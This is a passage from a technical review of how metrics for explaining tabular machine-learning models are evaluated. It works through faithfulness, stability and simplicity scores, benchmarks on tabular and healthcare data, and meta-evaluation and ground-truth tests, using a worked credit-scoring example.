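| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Continuity |
| Contrastivity | It shows why the model gave this output and not another | – |
| Covariate complexity | Its features and their interactions make sense to people | – |
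| Compactness | It is short | Parsimony |
| Composition | Its format is clear | – |
| Confidence | It states how certain the prediction or the explanation is | – |
| Context | It suits the user's needs and expertise | – |
| Coherence | It agrees with what people already know | Plausibility |
| Controllability | The user can correct it or interact with it | – |

The remaining two of the seven are coverage, meaning that the method explains every case, and efficiency, which mostly means it is fast.

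Researchers have given these properties very unequal attention. Of the 41 groups of metrics, 21 measure faithfulness at least in part, while only one measures efficiency. Nauta and colleagues also looked at how 312 papers tested the explanation methods they introduced. A third gave only illustrative examples, and most of those that measured anything covered only one or two of the twelve properties.

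Studies sometimes use the same name for different properties, which can mislead anyone comparing them. "Consistency" in the table means that identical rows get identical explanations. In Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, it means that different rows get different explanations. In a healthcare study discussed below, it means that two explanation methods agree with each other. Velmurugan and colleagues found similar conflicts in the use of "completeness", which can refer to how many rows an explanation covers or to how much of the model's behaviour it describes.

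Some metrics were made for images and make little sense for tables. The clearest case is localisation, which checks whether an explanation highlights the right region, such as the pixels that show the dog in a photograph. Rows of a table have no such spatial structure, as Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. They left out localisation, which accounts for 6 of the 27 metrics in Quantus, the software library they used. They also left out tests that scramble a model's parameters, which they consider more useful for deep networks, and tests of theoretical requirements that apply only to certain explanation methods. The remaining metrics measure faithfulness, stability and simplicity.

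### Measuring stability

To measure stability, an evaluator makes n slightly changed copies of a row x, explains each one, and measures how far the new explanations are from the original. Write φ(x) for the attributions of row x and δ_k for the k-th small change. The two most common scores, which go back to Yeh and colleagues, are the average distance and the largest one:

$$\text{average sensitivity}=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert\varphi(x+\delta_k)-\varphi(x)\rVert$$

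$$\text{maximum sensitivity}=\max_{k}\,\lVert\varphi(x+\delta_k)-\varphi(x)\rVert$$

The local Lipschitz estimate divides each distance by the size of the change that caused it, and takes the largest ratio among the nearby rows N(x):

$$\text{local Lipschitz estimate}=\max_{x'\in N(x)}\frac{\lVert\varphi(x')-\varphi(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}$$

Lower is better for all three. For the two-bureau applicant, suppose that features can take values between 0 and 1, and compare her row (1,1,1) with the three rows in which one feature is 0.95 instead of 1:

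| Score | Shapley | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 0.087 | 0.117 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.106 | 0.150 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 2.12 | 3.00 |

The Shapley values are more stable on every stability score, but this doesn't count against ablation. When A drops to 0.95, the applicant's score stays at 4 because B still equals 1. Ablation's number for B rises from 0 to 0.15, because removing B would now lower the applicant's score by that much. The stability scores penalise ablation for this change, even though the correct explanation changed too.

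The scores also depend on the scale of the attributions. Dividing every attribution by 100 makes an explanation 100 times as stable by all three formulas, so comparing methods is fair only if their attributions are on the same scale or the evaluator rescales them first.

Tables also pose a problem for adding noise, because many columns can't change by a small amount. A bureau either has a record or does not. Software usually converts a category such as housing status into several 0/1 columns, and adding noise to these can produce an applicant who is 0.97 a tenant and 0.02 a homeowner. This noise has no effect on a decision tree that splits such a column at 0.5, so the tree's explanations may look stable only because the test never changed anything that affects its output.

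### Measuring simplicity

One can measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its features, as one counts the rules in a model. Most attribution methods give nearly every feature some small number, however, so the count depends on where the evaluator draws the line. The complexity score of Bhatt and colleagues avoids a cut-off. It is the entropy of the attributions' shares, which is the spread metric of Munoz and colleagues without the division that caps it at 1:

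$$p_i=\frac{|\varphi_i|}{\sum_j|\varphi_j|},\qquad \text{complexity}=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

The score is 0 when one feature has everything, and ln d when all d features have equal shares. The Shapley explanation (1.5, 1.5, 1) has shares of 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, which gives

$$-(2\times0.375\ln0.375+0.25\ln0.25)\approx1.08$$

The maximum for three features is ln 3, or about 1.10. The ablation explanation (0, 0, 1) scores 0.

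Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally important features that would produce the same score, which is easier to picture than the entropy itself. This number is 2.95 for the Shapley values and 1 for ablation. Entropy scores from different tables are hard to compare because the maximum rises with the number of columns, from 1.6 for 5 columns to 4.6 for 100.

Ablation's explanation is simpler only because it omits the late payment.

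### Perfect scores for a useless explanation

Suppose the lender sends the same explanation, (0, 0, 1) or "high debt", to everyone it refuses, including people with no debt. This explanation never changes, so its average sensitivity, maximum sensitivity and Lipschitz estimate are all 0. It names a single feature, so its complexity is 0 too. It gets the best possible result on every stability and simplicity score above without using the applicant's data or the model.

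One remedy is to add a test for the opposite fault. Löfström and colleagues list two complementary criteria. Identity requires that identical cases get identical explanations, and separability requires that different cases get different ones. The constant explanation meets the identity criterion but fails separability.

But random numbers would pass the separability test. *Interpretability in healthcare*, a comparison of LIME, SHAP and Anchors on medical data, found that LIME did worst on identity and best on separability on every dataset. Random sampling may explain both results. LIME draws its artificial rows at random, so two runs for the same patient can differ, and two patients will rarely get the same explanation. Separability is also the wrong requirement for some pairs of cases. If two applicants differ only in a column that the model ignores, they should get the same explanation.

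### A benchmark on 32 datasets

Pereira and colleagues published the broadest test of these scores on tables in May 2026. They took 32 classification datasets from the TabArena collection, with 748 to 76,000 rows and 4 to 1,776 features. (The averages they report for rows, features and classes are only possible with 31 datasets.) On each dataset they trained a logistic regression, a random forest and an XGBoost model, and explained individual predictions with three methods:

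- LIME, with 200 artificial rows per explanation and a kernel width of 0.1, which makes the neighbourhood very narrow
- Kernel SHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any model, also with 200 samples
- ablation, with each feature's average as the baseline

For each dataset, they chose up to five rows per class that all three models had predicted correctly, and up to five that all three had got wrong. They then calculated the faithfulness estimate, average sensitivity, maximum sensitivity, complexity and selectivity. Selectivity removes features one after another, starting with the one that the explanation ranks highest, and tracks how much of the model's output remains, so a lower score is better.

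The results are averages for ten bands of model performance, from 50–55% to 95–100% on the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), with correct and wrong predictions kept apart. That makes 20 averages for each method and metric, and they cover these ranges:

| Metric | Better | LIME | Kernel SHAP | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | higher | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
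| Selectivity | lower | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |
| Average sensitivity | lower | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Maximum sensitivity | lower | 0.13 to 0.63 | 1.21 to 3.14 | 0.52 to 12.80 |
| Complexity | lower | 2.43 to 4.97 | 2.57 to 5.22 | 1.48 to 3.18 |

Ablation scores highest by a wide margin on the faithfulness estimate, and in most bands its best results are between 0.98 and 1. Pereira and colleagues suspect that this is because the method and the metric share a logic. The two-bureau example supports their suspicion, since ablation got a perfect +1 there because the metric repeats its removals. Its averages here fall short of 1, probably because of small differences in settings. Kernel SHAP's second place and LIME's third therefore mainly reflect how closely each method resembles ablation.

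Dembinsky and colleagues warn of the same circularity in counterfactual methods. Many of these methods search for a counterfactual that is plausible and close to the original row, so a good plausibility or closeness score is not independent evidence that the counterfactual is good.

Selectivity is a fairer comparison because it removes features cumulatively. The three methods score almost the same on it, with averages at most 0.041 apart within any one band. LIME's numbers barely correlate with the effects of removing single features, yet its feature order does about as well as ablation's. All three orders may be good, or selectivity may not separate good orders from bad ones on these tables. Scoring a random order would have helped to settle the question, and Dembinsky and colleagues recommend such baselines when nobody knows what a good score looks like.

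On stability, LIME has the lowest maximum sensitivity in all 20 comparisons, but ablation has lower average sensitivity than LIME in 10 of them. Ablation's explanations are usually stable but occasionally change sharply, with a maximum sensitivity of 72.6 in one comparison. Tree ensembles could produce this pattern, since their output is flat between splits and jumps when a small change in the input crosses one.

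The most stable method thus has the weakest faithfulness estimates (LIME comes last in 19 of 20 comparisons), and its settings may explain both results. Under the usual Gaussian formula, a kernel width of 0.1 gives an artificial row at distance 1 a weight of

$$e^{-1/(2\times0.1^2)}=e^{-50}\approx2\times10^{-22}$$

Pereira and colleagues standardised the numerical features, so a difference of one standard deviation in a single feature is a distance of 1. If most artificial rows were that far away, the regression had almost nothing to learn from. They used ridge regression, which pulls coefficients towards zero when the data carry little weight, and such coefficients hardly change from row to row. LIME would then be stable for much the same reason as the lender who always gives debt as the reason. This explanation is a conjecture, but Pereira and colleagues also suggest that a very narrow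 neighbourhood may miss too much of the model's behaviour.

Kernel SHAP's settings probably hurt it in a different way. It uses regression to estimate one number per feature, and 200 samples are few for tables that average 93 features and far too few for the one with 1,776. Two runs on the same row can therefore differ, and this sampling error shows up as instability in a sensitivity score.

Ablation gives the simplest explanations and Kernel SHAP the most complex. In the top performance band, Kernel SHAP's average complexity for wrong predictions is 5.22, equivalent to about 185 equally important features, while Ablation's is 2.57, equivalent to about 13. Complexity correlates at 0.71 with the number of features in the dataset, the strongest such correlation among the five metrics. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, because the maximum complexity, ln d, rises with the number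 of features, d.

Pereira and colleagues conclude that a dataset's complexity affects the quality of explanations more than the model's performance does. The evidence that complexity matters is thin, since the correlations for the other metrics are only weak to moderate. The claim that performance matters less is more convincing. LIME's faithfulness estimates tend to be lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones, but ablation's are lower in only half of the bands. There is no reason why estimates should be lower for wrong predictions, because a developer needs an accurate account of a wrong prediction to find the error.

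The benchmark has other limits. A dataset with two classes contributes at most ten correct and ten wrong predictions, so a few unusual rows can shift a band's average. The benchmark also kept the settings of LIME and Kernel SHAP fixed and included no neural networks or foundation models. In some bands, LIME's average sensitivity is higher than its maximum sensitivity (0.374 against 0.344 for correct predictions in the top band). This is impossible if both scores use the same changed rows and the same scale, so the two lines of the table should not be compared.

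### Four healthcare tables

*Explainability in action* (Qureshi, Noor and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025) found the opposite order for LIME and SHAP on stability. It used four public medical datasets with 520 to 26,284 rows, covering caesarean sections, diabetic eye disease, breast cancer and early diabetes. The study explained a random forest with LIME, TreeSHAP and Anchors, which produces if–then rules. It also scored the built-in explanations of two other models, an explainable boosting machine and TabNet, a neural network that selects features for each row.

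Their stability score adds a little random noise to the row and sums the absolute changes in the attributions. LIME's explanations changed by 0.042 to 0.067 on average and TreeSHAP's by 0.0002 to 0.013, so TreeSHAP was more stable on all four datasets. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly, without the sampling error of Kernel SHAP. The two studies also used different LIME software and stability scores, so their numbers are not comparable, but the reversal is a good reason not to conclude from the benchmark that Shapley values are unstable.

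Their fidelity score has the same kind of circularity as the faithfulness estimate, this time in favour of SHAP. It compares the model's output with the output implied by the explanation, which for SHAP is the baseline output plus all the attributions. These two outputs are equal by the definition of Shapley values, so TreeSHAP scored 1.000 on every dataset. Qureshi and colleagues say that this is an expected property and not evidence of superiority.

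LIME scored between 0.79 and 0.89. An approximation's average error can look tolerable even when it often gets the model's decision wrong. For diabetic eye disease, LIME's approximation was off by an average of 0.17 in predicted probability, but it matched the forest's yes-or-no prediction for only 54% of patients, hardly better than a coin toss.

To score simplicity, Qureshi and colleagues counted the features whose attribution exceeded a given fraction of the largest one. At a 1% threshold, LIME used exactly 10 features for every patient in all four datasets. The LIME software reports 10 features by default, so its score reflects that setting. TreeSHAP used between 15 and 25 features.

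TabNet comes close to the constant explanation in practice. On the breast cancer data, its explanations were the simplest at every cut-off and the most stable, with an average change that rounds to 0.0000. But it classified only 43% of patients correctly, while the other four models classified at least 96% correctly. Choosing a model by its explanation scores alone would therefore have meant choosing the least accurate one. Qureshi and colleagues warn readers to consider TabNet's simplicity and stability alongside its accuracy.

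Anchors requires its rules to be accurate, which can make them long, narrow or unstable. For diabetic eye disease, its rules needed 11 to 17 conditions on average to reach the required precision, and each covered only 1 or 2% of patients. On the breast cancer data, its rules had only about two conditions, but a tiny amount of noise usually changed which features they used.

The study also measured how far LIME and TreeSHAP agreed on the order of the most important features. The abstract of the 2025 preprint of *Explainability in action* described their agreement as moderate to high. In the published version, the average rank correlations are 0.66 for early diabetes, 0.46 for caesarean sections, 0.16 for breast cancer and 0.08 for eye disease. On the last two datasets, a doctor's view of which features mattered most to the same forest would depend largely on which method the hospital used.

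### Merging the scores

Dembinsky and colleagues describe several ways to combine the many metrics into a single overall score, but find no consensus on which to use. For example, one can scale each metric by its theoretical limits or by the results of a random explanation, and then take a weighted sum or a harmonic mean.

The two-bureau applicant shows what can go wrong. Compare her Shapley values with the constant explanation "high debt", (0, 0, 1), and put three scores on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Faithfulness is the correlation when features are removed in pairs, stability is 1/(1 + Lipschitz estimate), and simplicity is 1 − complexity/ln 3:

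| Score | Shapley | "High debt" for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 1 | 0 |
| Stability | 0.32 | 1 |
| Simplicity | 0.01 | 1 |
| **Average** | **0.45** | **0.67** |

The constant explanation has the highest overall score despite having the worst possible faithfulness, because its stability and simplicity make up for it, even though they are easy to achieve and faithfulness matters most. If the evaluator removed single features instead of pairs, the constant explanation would score a perfect 1 overall and the Shapley values would score 0.11. Testing more applicants would usually lower the constant explanation's faithfulness, but never its stability or simplicity.

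The result also depends on the weights. With pairs removed, the Shapley values score higher once faithfulness counts for more than about 45% of the total. They also score higher under a harmonic mean, 0.04 against 0, because a zero on any property makes the whole score zero. Someone who sees only the final number can't tell which of these choices produced it, or whether a low score means the explanation is false, unstable or merely long, and a developer would respond differently to each.

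Nauta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting several properties side by side. Dembinsky and colleagues add that, when in doubt, faithfulness is the most critical. A lender could follow both recommendations by setting a minimum for faithfulness and comparing simplicity only among the explanations that reach it. The lender would have to choose the minimum itself, since Löfström and colleagues found no threshold of acceptable quality in the 15 surveys they searched.

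## Testing a metric's reliability without a known answer

A lender that sets a minimum faithfulness score assumes that the score measures faithfulness. This assumption is much harder to check than the credit model's predictions. The lender can wait to see whether a borrower defaults, but no later event will show whether a late-payment record contributed 1.5 points to the model's score for that borrower. There is usually no ground truth, meaning an explanation known to be right, to compare the lender's explanation with. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning.

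Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, trace how the lack of a known correct explanation affects metrics. A model makes a prediction from a row of data, an explanation method explains the prediction, and a metric scores the explanation. One can check the row and the prediction, but not the explanation. Because the metric takes the explanation as input, one can't check its score either. If an explanation gets 0.9 for faithfulness, there is no correct score to compare that with. The exceptions are models whose workings are known.

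### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bank uses applicants' height as a measure of creditworthiness. Two clerks with a tape measure will get the same number for an applicant, and so will the same clerk a week later. The measurement is reliable, meaning it gives consistent results under consistent conditions, but it is not valid, because it does not measure creditworthiness.

An unreliable metric can't be valid. If a metric scores the same explanation 0.9 today and 0.2 tomorrow, it isn't measuring faithfulness or any other property of the explanation. Reliability tests can therefore identify a bad metric without any ground truth, but they can't show that a metric is good.

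For the two-bureau applicant, the correlation test favours ablation when it removes features one at a time and Shapley values when it removes them in pairs. Each version gives the same result every time, so both are perfectly reliable, but they cannot both be valid measures of the same property.

### How MetaQuantus works

Hedström and colleagues developed MetaQuantus, a software framework that tests metrics by changing only the things one can check, namely the input and the model. It works as follows:

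1. Choose what to change. Input changes add random noise to the row or image. Model changes multiply a neural network's weights by random factors that average 1.
2. Make minor changes, which leave the predicted class as it was. For images, this might be noise between −0.001 and 0.001.
3. Make disruptive changes, which alter the predicted class. For images, this might be noise between 0 and 1.
4. After each change, explain the class that the model originally predicted, and score the new explanation.
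5. Compare the scores before and after. They should stay much the same after minor changes and get worse after disruptive ones.

The comparison has two parts. The first, intra-consistency, uses the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which gives a low p-value when one set of scores is systematically higher than another. If q is the list of original scores, q′_k the list after the k-th change and d the p-value, then

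$$\mathrm{IAC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}d(q,q'_k)$$

This should be high after minor changes and low after disruptive ones. The second part, inter-consistency (IEC), compares several explanation methods. After minor changes, it is the share of cases in which a method keeps its rank. After disruptive changes, it is the share in which a method's score gets worse. The overall result is an average, with 1 as the best value:

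$$\mathrm{MC}=\tfrac14\bigl(\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{minor}}+1-\mathrm{IAC}_{\text{disruptive}}+\mathrm{IEC}_{\text{minor}}+\mathrm{IEC}_{\text{disruptive}}\bigr)$$

Hedström and colleagues tested ten metrics on four image datasets. These are the ImageNet results for five of them. Each range covers the input test and the model test. Pixel flipping works much like selectivity, but on pixels.

| Metric | Overall | Rank kept after minor change | Score worse after disruption |
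|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.70 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.57–0.86 |
| Local Lipschitz estimate | 0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Maximum sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.02–0.45 |
| Complexity | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.12–0.23 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.48 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.47–0.55 |

The result for faithfulness correlation is worse than it looks because the ImageNet test compared only three explanation methods, so each would keep its rank a third of the time even if the ranks were random. A change too small to affect the prediction reshuffled the ranking about as much as chance would, so anyone who used this metric to choose among the three methods would have been choosing largely at random.

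None of the ten metrics scored close to 1 overall, partly because of the formula. When scores have not shifted systematically, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they average 0.5. A metric whose scores fluctuate only slightly and randomly in response to minor changes will therefore get about 0.5 for the first term and at most about 0.875 overall. In the full ImageNet results, 15 of the 20 values for the first term lie between 0.45 and 0.59.

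The disruption test has a more serious problem, because it assumes that explanations get worse when the prediction changes. Suppose that a disruptive change turns the applicant's row from (1, 1, 1) into (0, 0, 1), which the lender would approve. Ablation and Shapley values both explain the new score as (0, 0, 1), which matches the effect of removing any set of features. Infidelity for pairs correctly improves, from 3 to 0 for ablation and from 1.5 to 0 for Shapley values, but MetaQuantus would count that against infidelity. Comprehensiveness would do better on the test because it tends to fall whether or not the explanation got worse. Removing features can lower the new score of 1 by at most 1, compared with 4 before the change.

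A failure after minor changes is therefore more informative than one after disruptive changes. It means that small differences between explanation methods may be noise for this model and dataset.

All the experiments used images, and Hedström and colleagues left tabular data to future work. Adapting the tests would take some thought, because boosted trees have no network weights to multiply. They also usually ignore tiny noise on yes/no columns, so almost any metric would pass the minor test.

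### A meaningless metric that passes

MetaQuantus gives a metric access to the row, the model, the explanation method and the class originally predicted. That is enough to build a metric that passes without ever reading an explanation:

$$M=\begin{cases}1+b & \text{if the model still makes its original decision}\\ b & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bonus b depends only on the method's name. Let b be 0.2 for ablation, 0.1 for LIME and 0 for Shapley values, so that it decreases in alphabetical order.

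For the refused applicant, M scores the three methods 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. By definition, minor changes leave the decision the same and disruptive changes reverse it. Every score and rank therefore stays the same after a minor change, and every score falls by 1 after a disruptive one. If identical scores count as a p-value of 1, all four terms are 1 or very close to it on a reasonable number of rows. M would beat all ten metrics in the ImageNet test, even though it would still rank ablation first if ablation's attributions were random numbers.

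Hedström and colleagues themselves say that reliability does not imply validity and warn against misreading the results. M shows how much the two can differ.

### Psychometric tests

Psychologists have the same difficulty with personality tests, since nobody can look up a person's true level of extraversion. They developed statistics for checking whether raters and tests at least agree. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied these statistics to explanations of a neural network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 86% accuracy. They used 10,000 test images to compare four explanation methods and an edge detector, which outlines objects without using the network.

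They examined the faithfulness estimate and a metric that removes pixels one after another and averages the fall in the network's output. It comes in two versions. One removes the most important pixels first, so large falls are good, and the other removes the least important first, so small falls are good. They asked three things about these metrics:

- Does a metric rank the explanation methods in the same order for every image? This is inter-rater reliability, with each image in the role of a rater.
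- If an image gets a high score under one explanation method, does it also get a high score under the others? This is inter-method reliability.
- Do different metrics of faithfulness agree about the same explanations? This is internal consistency.

For the first, they used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement D_o with the disagreement D_e expected by chance:

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

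Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and the faithfulness estimate never got above 0.18. An average over many images is therefore weak evidence of which method will score best on the next image.

That isn't necessarily a flaw in the metric, because one method may really be better for some rows and not for others. In the two-bureau example, Shapley values and ablation give identical attributions for an applicant with only one late-payment record, so no metric should score one above the other for that applicant.

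A metric can consistently make an explanation look faithful to a network when it isn't. The two versions of the pixel-removal metric ranked the methods in opposite orders. The version that removes the least important pixels first ranked the edge detector among the best, and did so consistently across images, even though the edge detector ignores the network.

The two versions also conflict on SHAP. Their scores for it had a correlation of 0.77 across images, which means they tended to disagree, because a large fall in the network's output counts in favour of an explanation in one version and against it in the other. A likely reason is that the output falls more easily for some images than for others, whichever pixels are removed, so both scores partly measure the image rather than the explanation.

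*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) later reused the first two tests, again on images. It also treats reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) applied similar tests to tabular data, using the Wine Quality dataset, which has 11 features. Their explanations describe which features make a neural network uncertain, not which drive its prediction, so the results are only indirect evidence about ordinary attributions.

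Their faithfulness metric, feature flipping, replaces the top features and tracks how the network's uncertainty changes. It did very well on the table and badly on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits:

| Feature flipping | Wine Quality | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between explanation methods about which cases score high | 0.82 | 0.04 |
| Agreement between cases about the ranking of methods | 0.85 | 0.26 |

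Poor results on images therefore may not carry over to tables. But the 0.82 is weak evidence for the metric. A score that ignored the explanation and measured only the network's uncertainty for each wine would get a perfect 1 on that test, because it would be the same for every method. The 0.85 is harder to get by accident, though M would also reach it because of its alphabetical bonus. Schiller and colleagues used 100 rows in each of five splits of the data and present their experiments as illustrations, not general conclusions.

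Relative input stability, a metric related to the Lipschitz estimate, rated SHAP as the most stable of the five methods. Yet when Schiller and colleagues ran SHAP again on the same wine with a different random seed, the two rankings of the features had a rank correlation of about 0.01. The metric did not detect this instability. SHAP had spread its attributions almost evenly over the 11 features, with an average complexity of 2.38 against a maximum of ln 11, or 2.40, and nearly equal attributions change little in size even if their order is random. The ranking test did show a problem with the metric, since its order of the methods barely agreed between different wines (0.14).

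### Comparison with random explanations

A metric should at least give a real explanation a better score than random numbers. Hedström and colleagues trace this expectation to work by Rieger and Hansen in 2020. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a more general quantity, diagnosticity. Take two explanations u and v, of which u is more faithful. The diagnosticity of a metric F is the probability that F also scores u as more faithful:

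$$D(F)=P(u\succ_F v\mid u\succ v)$$

A metric that ranks pairs at random scores 0.5. It is hard to know that u is more faithful, but this seems safe to assume when u is a real explanation and the other is random, and such pairs are easy to produce.

Checking that a metric scores a real explanation above a shuffled one is not always a safe test of the metric. Suppose we shuffle the Shapley values (1.5, 1.5, 1) into (1.5, 1, 1.5). With single removals, the correlation is −1 for the real explanation and +0.5 for the shuffled one, so the metric fails. With pairs, the correlations are +1 and −0.5, so it passes. But Shapley values are a poor guide to the effect of removing a single record, and the metric correctly reflected this, so the first result doesn't prove that single removals are a bad test.

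Passing the test also proves little, because it shows only that the score depends on which feature gets which number. The made-up explanation (0, 0, 4) exaggerates the effect of debt fourfold, but the metric still passes. With single removals, that explanation scores +1 and both shuffled versions score −0.5.

Comparing explanation methods with random numbers is still worthwhile, because it takes little computation and a metric that can't tell any method from random numbers is useless for choosing between them. Tomsett and colleagues scored 100 random pixel orders and found that SHAP did worse than random when the least important pixels were removed first. This was partly because SHAP gives some pixels negative numbers, and the metric removed those first. On the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, SHAP beat the random orders. For tabular data, neither Katakam's retraining experiment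 nor the benchmark on 32 datasets included a random comparison.

### Agreement among metrics

If several faithfulness metrics independently favour the same explanation method, that seems a reason to believe them. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) is the largest comparison of this kind. It covered 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics, using images, 3D scans and 3D point clouds, but no tables.

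They tested whether the ranks that different metrics gave a method varied less than random ranks would. On images, the ranks for four of the methods passed this test in only about 27% of cases, and random ranks would pass 10% of the time at the significance level they used. One of the four was occlusion, the image counterpart of ablation. The ranks for Kernel SHAP were consistent much more often, but the faithfulness metrics mostly placed it near the bottom.

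The three complexity metrics agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues don't trust them. The metrics agree because they share the assumption that each pixel can be treated separately. They therefore rate a few scattered pixels as simpler than one compact region, although people would probably find the region easier to understand.

In the results for 3D scans, three faithfulness metrics, including the faithfulness estimate and faithfulness correlation, ranked all 17 methods in exactly the same order. The methods in third to ninth place and in 13th to 16th place also appear in the order in which the table lists them. This suggests that the scores were nearly tied and that the software broke the ties by list position. If so, the perfect agreement between the metrics has nothing to do with the explanations.

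Agreement is therefore good evidence only if the metrics work differently and their scores clearly separate the methods. Disagreement is also ambiguous. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that faithfulness metrics seem to measure different aspects of an explanation, and Shanklin and colleagues trace many of the conflicts to differences in what each metric specifies. On the wine table, Schiller and colleagues compared two metrics that are both meant to capture whether added uncertainty shows up in the explanation, and found correlations between −0.11 and 0.09. They conclude that the metrics provide complementary information. That may be true, but the metrics would also be uncorrelated if one of them measured nothing.

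### Explanations tuned to the metric

Even a fairly good metric becomes less trustworthy once people use it to produce the explanations it will judge. Suppose the lender searches for the attribution with the lowest infidelity when pairs of features are removed. For the two-bureau applicant, the falls for AB, AC and BC are 3, 1 and 1, so the search has to solve

$$\varphi_A+\varphi_B=3,\qquad \varphi_A+\varphi_C=1,\qquad \varphi_B+\varphi_C=1$$

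The only solution is (1.5, 1.5, −0.5). Its infidelity is 0, which is better than that of both Shapley values and ablation. But it attributes a half-point reduction in the applicant's risk score to her high debt, even though high debt adds a point to every applicant's score.

Ordinary tuning can have a similar effect. If a lender tunes LIME's bandwidth, ν, to maximize its correlation with single removals, it will choose a value below about 0.85, and the explanation will rank debt first. If it tunes for removals of pairs instead, it will choose a higher value, and the late-payment records will rank first. LIME gets a correlation of +1 in both cases, so the lender can report either choice as the most faithful setting.

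Even without tuning, an explanation method has an advantage on a metric that works the same way it does, as ablation does on the faithfulness estimate. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that such a test in effect treats the metric as the ground truth.

One precaution is to judge explanations by metrics that played no part in producing them. The explanation (1.5, 1.5, −0.5) scores 2.25 on infidelity with single removals, which is worse than both Shapley values and ablation. Faithfulness correlation with pairs would not detect the problem, because it uses the same removals as the search and gives a perfect +1. How much the metrics differ therefore matters more than how many there are. *DeepFaith* (2025) presents a method for producing highly faithful explanations and evaluates it on ten faithfulness metrics, using tests that include two tabular tasks. Good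 scores on all ten would be strong evidence if the metrics had no influence on the method's design or training, and much weaker evidence otherwise.

Klein and colleagues took a different precaution and tuned their explanation methods by eye, so that the tuning would not bias the metrics' scores. But tuning by eye favours settings whose output looks plausible. Tuning can also bias the tests of the metrics themselves, since Hedström and colleagues also propose using MetaQuantus to choose a metric's settings. A metric tuned that way will do well on the reliability tests, as M does, and will need other evidence that it measures faithfulness.

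## Testing metrics on models whose workings are known

The meaningless metric M passed the reliability tests because they did not check whether it could distinguish right explanations from wrong ones. Checking this requires a case where the right explanation is known. The tester then uses the metric to score that explanation and a wrong one, and sees whether the right one scores better. M would fail because it gives the same score to any two explanations labelled with the same method's name.

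Researchers have looked for such cases in data that follow a known formula, in models with known behaviour, and in transparent models. Nearly all of them have used these cases to evaluate explanation methods, not metrics. A benchmark that compares LIME and SHAP with the truth shows which comes closer, but not whether infidelity or faithfulness correlation would also rate that method as better. The exception is a study of decision trees, discussed below, which evaluates four metrics.

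### Data from a known formula

Barr, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Ground Truth Explainability on Tabular Data*, published a generator of artificial tables for studying explanation methods. Several of them worked for the lender Capital One. The generator works as follows:

1. The user chooses how the values in each informative column are distributed and how strongly the columns correlate. A copula, a mathematical device for setting these two things separately, produces the rows.
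2. The generator can add redundant columns, which are random weighted sums of the informative ones, and nuisance columns, which are pure noise.
3. A formula that uses only the informative columns gives each row a number. An S-shaped curve turns the number into a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a yes/no label.

In the simplest demonstration, the label depended on the first of two columns. A logistic regression learned a weight of 11.98 for the first column and 0.04 for the second. The SHAP values agreed with both the formula and the model, as they were about a hundred times as large for the first column as for the second.

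Barr and colleagues next correlated the two informative columns, which seemed to shrink the SHAP values. When they explained the same network against uncorrelated baseline data, the values looked essentially as they had without the correlation, so the difference had come from the baseline and not from anything the network had learned.

They then added two redundant and two nuisance columns and trained a new network. The attributions changed considerably, although the formula stayed the same. SHAP may have been wrong, or the new network may have used the redundant columns. We can't tell which from the formula, because it describes the data and not the network.

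Agarwal and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in earlier synthetic benchmarks. Suppose that defaults depend only on A, the record at bureau 1, and that B always agrees with A. A model that uses only B is then as accurate as one that uses only A. An explanation that attributes the first model's predictions to B is correct, but a benchmark based on the formula would count it as an error.

Agarwal and colleagues designed their own generator, SynthGauss, to prevent this. It places the rows in well-separated clusters, keeps the columns independent within each cluster, and decides cluster by cluster which columns affect the label. They prove that any accurate model trained on such data will follow the intended explanation. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) object in *XAI-Units* that the guarantee does not cover the imperfect models that training usually produces. Independence also removes overlapping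 columns such as A and B, which are a large part of why real tables are hard to explain.

### Three regimes and an overfitted network

Before the retraining experiment on real tables, Katakam compared the same five explanation methods on synthetic ones. Each table had 5,000 rows, 20 columns and three classes. A formula gave every class a score, random noise was added, and the class with the highest score became the label. The tables came in three regimes:

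- Linear: each score is a weighted sum of the first five columns.
- Sparse: the scores are curved functions of the first five columns, such as sin(x₀) + x₁².
- Interaction: the scores contain products of the first six columns, such as x₀x₁ + x₂.

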